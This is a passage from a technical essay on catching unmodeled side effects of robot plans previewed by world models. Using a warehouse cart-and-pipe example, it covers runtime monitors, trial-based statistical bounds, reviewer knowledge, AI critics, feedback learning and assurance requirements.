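where the threshold λ comes from successful runs. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes several variants. Check-VLA tests the actions that a robot has committed to against a separate world model that stays fixed during the run. Another system sorts runs into successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases. Feedback World Model corrects the predictor's state with each new observation, so later predictions start from what really happened.

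In the warehouse, the preview shows a flat plate. If the ceiling camera sees the edge dip as the front wheels roll on, the robot can stop and back off. This works whether the model mispredicted the bending, the preview failed to show it or the reviewer overlooked it. With another sensor, the monitor can also catch harms for which the world model has no variable. For a pressure gauge on the coolant line, the monitor needs only the prediction that the pressure will stay the same. *MAIA* (2026) adds force and torque readings to a world model to anticipate trouble in tasks where the robot presses against objects, since cameras show this contact poorly.

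The alarm depends on what its designers count as a normal run. *Foresight* (2026) detects failures in long robot tasks from a world model's latent states, and its training runs need only a label for success or failure. This saves a lot of labeling, but if success means only that the cart arrived, a haul that delivers the cart and cracks the pipe counts as a success. A threshold set on such runs treats the damage as normal. Klassen and colleagues suggest that monitoring should track side effects that have occurred or might occur, as well as whether the goal is still achievable.

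False alarms add up over a run. If a monitor checks 60 times per haul and each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 45% of harmless hauls will stop at least once. Designers therefore have to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate over a whole run. *Foresight* calibrates its alarm on held-out successful runs, and its guarantee holds only if later conditions match those runs. Its world model is slow to run, which limits its use in fast tasks. A cart moving at one meter per second travels half a meter during a half-second delay, perhaps the full width of the plate.

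Even a fast alarm sounds only after something has begun to go wrong. If a plate is bending gradually, there is time to stop, but a brittle pipe may already have cracked. Even then, the alarm would let someone close the valve and cancel the next haul.

### Small first steps

A person can also try a plan on a small scale before approving all of it. If each trial causes harm with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the largest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

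q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

| Harmless trials | 3/n | Exact 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

In the example of 1,000 plans, about 3.2% of the approved plans carried a harm their previews did not show. At that rate, 30 trials would all be harmless 38% of the time, so 30 harmless trials would be weak evidence that the rate is lower. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless trials, which is realistic for software in a sandbox but rarely for a heavy cart.

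The bound applies to whatever the trials sample. Crossing one plate a hundred times gives good evidence about that plate and almost none about the others. A hundred crossings of randomly chosen plates bound the share of dangerous plates in the building at about 3%, but every route could still include a dangerous plate. The trials also have to resemble the real haul. People keep first steps small to limit damage, but a light cart may cross safely where a heavy one would not.

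Measuring how close each trial came to causing harm avoids part of this problem. If the plate bends 0.5 millimeters under 50 kilograms and 1 millimeter under 100, it should bend about 5 millimeters under 500, provided bending stays proportional to load. If the gap between the plate and the pipe below is 4 millimeters, those two light trials are enough to reject the 500-kilogram haul. Hundreds of trials at the same light loads would not have revealed the risk if they had recorded only "no damage". The method works only if someone thinks to measure bending and has a gauge to do it.

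Delayed harms defeat the bound. If the pipe starts to leak a day after the crossing, 300 crossings in one afternoon will all look harmless by evening. When only a share s of the harms appears while somebody is still watching, the clean record limits q × s, and the bound on q becomes

q ≤ 3/(n × s)

If only 10% of harms appear in time (s = 10%), 300 trials give an upper bound of 10% instead of 1%. If none appear in time, the trials give no bound. Each crossing may also weaken the plate. With such cumulative damage, the trials are not independent, and the 301st crossing can crack the pipe even if the first 300 did not.

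### What the reviewer knows

A reviewer who has read the building's drawings can supply the fact that the model lacks. How much this helps depends partly on the choices the system offers. Nguyen and colleagues designed a method for cases where the planner has only partial information about the user's preferences, and it lets the user pick from a diverse set of plans. Klassen and colleagues point out that a user who knows about effects outside the model might also use this choice to avoid side effects that the model can neither predict nor represent.

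The benefit is greatest for a reviewer who is only slightly worried. In the earlier example, the short route is worth 10, the longer route is worth 9, and a cracked pipe subtracts 9. If the reviewer sees only the short route and thinks the pipe will crack with probability p, approving has an expected value of 10 − 9p and rejecting has a value of 0, so approving is better even if the crack is certain. If the reviewer sees both routes, the longer one is better once p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. The reviewer knows no more about the pipe than before, but can now act on a mild suspicion by giving up only 1 in value.

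This works only if the plans differ in their unmodeled side effects. A planner can measure diversity only with the variables in its model, so it may offer three routes that differ in speed and distance from the shelves but all cross the same plate. A reviewer who needs 90 seconds for each video would also need four and a half minutes to review three plans for each haul. Klassen and colleagues concede that picking a plan may require more effort than people can always spare.

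Reviewers could apply their knowledge more easily if they knew what the model leaves out. A preview could list what the model tracks ("shelves, people, cart") and what it has no data on ("load limits, anything under the floor"). Researchers in model reconciliation already study how a planner can explain its model to a person who understands the situation differently. According to Klassen and colleagues, that work assumes the planner's model is complete, so the explanations correct the person. In the warehouse, the model is missing information, so the reviewer would have to correct it.

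### Critics that name missing consequences

If no one present has seen the drawings, an AI critic could read the plan and the preview and use general knowledge to name consequences missing from the preview. Because it relies on general knowledge, it would raise the same objection in both warehouses.

The value of a critic therefore depends on inspections. In the example, reviewers approved 937 plans, of which 37 were harmful, and 30 of those harms were missing from the previews. Suppose a critic objects to 200 of the 937 plans, including 20 of those 30. If someone inspects all 200 and cancels the 20 dangerous ones, 917 plans go ahead and 17 of them are harmful, which lowers the harmful share from 3.9% to 1.9%. If nobody can inspect and the reviewers reject all 200, the share is 2.3%, and they also give up 180 harmless deliveries. A critic that objects to every plan doesn't help an inspector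 decide where to start.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments on office agents and Sun and colleagues' experiments on advice come closest to testing such a critic. The gains were inconsistent for the agents and clearer for the advice.

These results don't measure the share of harms missing from a preview that a critic would name, or how many false alarms it would raise for each real harm it named. Experimenters could measure both in a simulated warehouse. They would remove one variable, such as the pipes, from all of the world model's training data, run plans that damage the pipes, and compare the critic's objections with the simulator's record.

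A second world model is a poor check on the first if both learned from the same sensors and recordings. Two models that each miss 30% of harms would together miss only 9% if their misses were independent. But neither model includes a pipe that no camera recorded, so adding the second doesn't help predict damage to it. A second model may still catch errors that came from the first one's training, such as a ball that reverses direction for no reason. To catch damage to the pipe, it needs a different sensor, different recordings or another source of knowledge.

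### Learning from damage that has already happened

If all these checks fail, the resulting damage still provides information that the model lacked. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) shows how a robot that starts with no information about its side effects can use feedback to learn to avoid them. The robot keeps its original model for the task and collects feedback on which actions do damage. It uses that feedback to train a second model, which predicts the penalty for side effects in situations the robot has not met, and then plans again with both models.

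The task keeps priority, but the user can allow some slack, meaning extra time or other resources that the robot may use to avoid damage. The algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all damage by solving the task twice, once normally and once with every damaging action disabled, and taking the difference in resources used. If the short route takes 100 seconds and the longer one 112, the slack is 12 seconds. If the manager allows only 5 seconds, the robot will keep damaging pipes. In the test problems, the necessary slack was typically within 15% of what the task normally uses.

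Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings and compared several kinds of feedback. In one setting, a robot pushes a box across a room and can dirty a rug. In the other, a car can splash pedestrians with water from puddles.

| Feedback | What the person does | Result when the damage was avoidable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random queries | states the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | much less damage after 500 queries |
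| Strict approval | rejects every randomly chosen action that does damage | much less damage after 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | rejects only actions that do severe damage | mild damage continues |
| Corrections | watches the robot and replaces bad actions | needs the fewest samples |
| Demonstrations | performs the whole task correctly | does not always reduce damage, even with more demonstrations |

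Each method has a practical drawback. People can rarely state exact penalties, corrections require someone to watch constantly, and demonstrations contain no information about situations the demonstrator never entered. The robot can also explore without a person, which worked well here. Because exploring can cause real damage, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using a simulator for risky settings, though the simulator would need to model that damage.

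Learning also suffered when the robot's description of its situation lacked the relevant feature. With the type of floor surface removed from its state, the box-pushing robot could register only whether it was pushing the box. It received a penalty for pushing on the rug and none for pushing elsewhere, but couldn't tell the two cases apart. The warehouse robot might do better because its state happens to include its position. If the learned penalty depends on position, the robot can learn to avoid plate 7 after one cracked pipe, even without a variable for pipes. It would still cross plate 12, which hides another pipe.

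The feedback method covers only side effects that follow immediately from a single action, happen every time, do not interfere with the task and are not critical to safety, so it does not cover a leak that starts an hour later. The new penalty changes the route but not the preview, because the model that predicts the scene stays the same.

A system can instead revise the world model itself. *Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026) uses a language model to write a small program that predicts the next state after each possible action. If the agent reaches a state that contradicts the prediction, the language model can revise the program after the episode. It also writes advice and memory programs for the agent. With all of this support, one decision model's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, rose from 46% to 86%. Some other combinations of models did slightly worse than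 with no support, and these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the world model. The method also depends on what the agent observes. If the pipe is in neither the prediction nor the observation, there is no contradiction to prompt a revision.

Where a person changes the surroundings instead, Saisubramanian and colleagues also give a way to choose the change. The robot shares a few sample runs of its plan, which are previews in effect, and a person who knows what could break picks the change with the highest value:

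value of a change = reduction in damage − cost of the change

In the warehouse, a steel sheet over the plate might cost 3 and prevent damage worth 9, for a net value of 6. In the box-pushing simulation, the program standing in for the person chose among 24 changes, such as covering the rug or moving a vase. After at most five sample runs, it found one that prevented the damage without altering the robot's path. The feedback method failed in that comparison, partly because the robot's state lacked the relevant features. The program, however, had a correct list of penalties.

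### What assurance practice asks for

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Ho et al., July 2026), a Stanford HAI policy brief, proposes that oversight should cover the validity of learned environments as well as what AI systems generate and what they may do. It concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. It also calls recordings of robots' actions and their results the scarcest input, because nobody can collect them from the web. The coverage check counts these same recordings.

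Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns this into requirements within an existing framework of AI principles. Four of them are directly relevant to previews.

- Fidelity: the operator validates the learned environment for its intended use.
- Safety: a system trained in simulation passes real-world validation before deployment, and it behaves safely when it meets conditions that the learned environment omitted, simplified or misrepresented.
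- Metrics: the operator measures physical validity, transfer to real conditions and safe performance at the limits of the model's competence.
- Accountability: a time-stamped record connects what the system perceived, the state it inferred and the action it took, along with model versions, safety-layer decisions and human interventions.

The safety requirement is the most useful of these for unmodeled side effects because it assumes that the model will leave something out. In the warehouse, the robot would stop if it detected an unexpected pressure reading or a sagging plate, whatever the preview showed. Tying validation to use also matters, because a model good enough for choosing among routes over solid concrete may not be good enough for routes that cross floor plates.

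The principles set no numerical thresholds, so an operator who asks for "real-world evidence" still has to decide how much is enough. Thirty harmless hauls and 3,000 would both count, but 3,000 would support a much stronger claim. The framework is a reference for design, contracts, audits and incident investigations, so its users could write a threshold into a contract.

For systems with previews, the operator should also record the predicted states for the approved plan and the exact video that the reviewer watched. After the pipe cracks, investigators will want to know whether the model failed to predict the crack, the preview failed to show it or the reviewer missed it. The inferred state and the model version help them check the first possibility, but they also need the predicted states and the video to check the other two.
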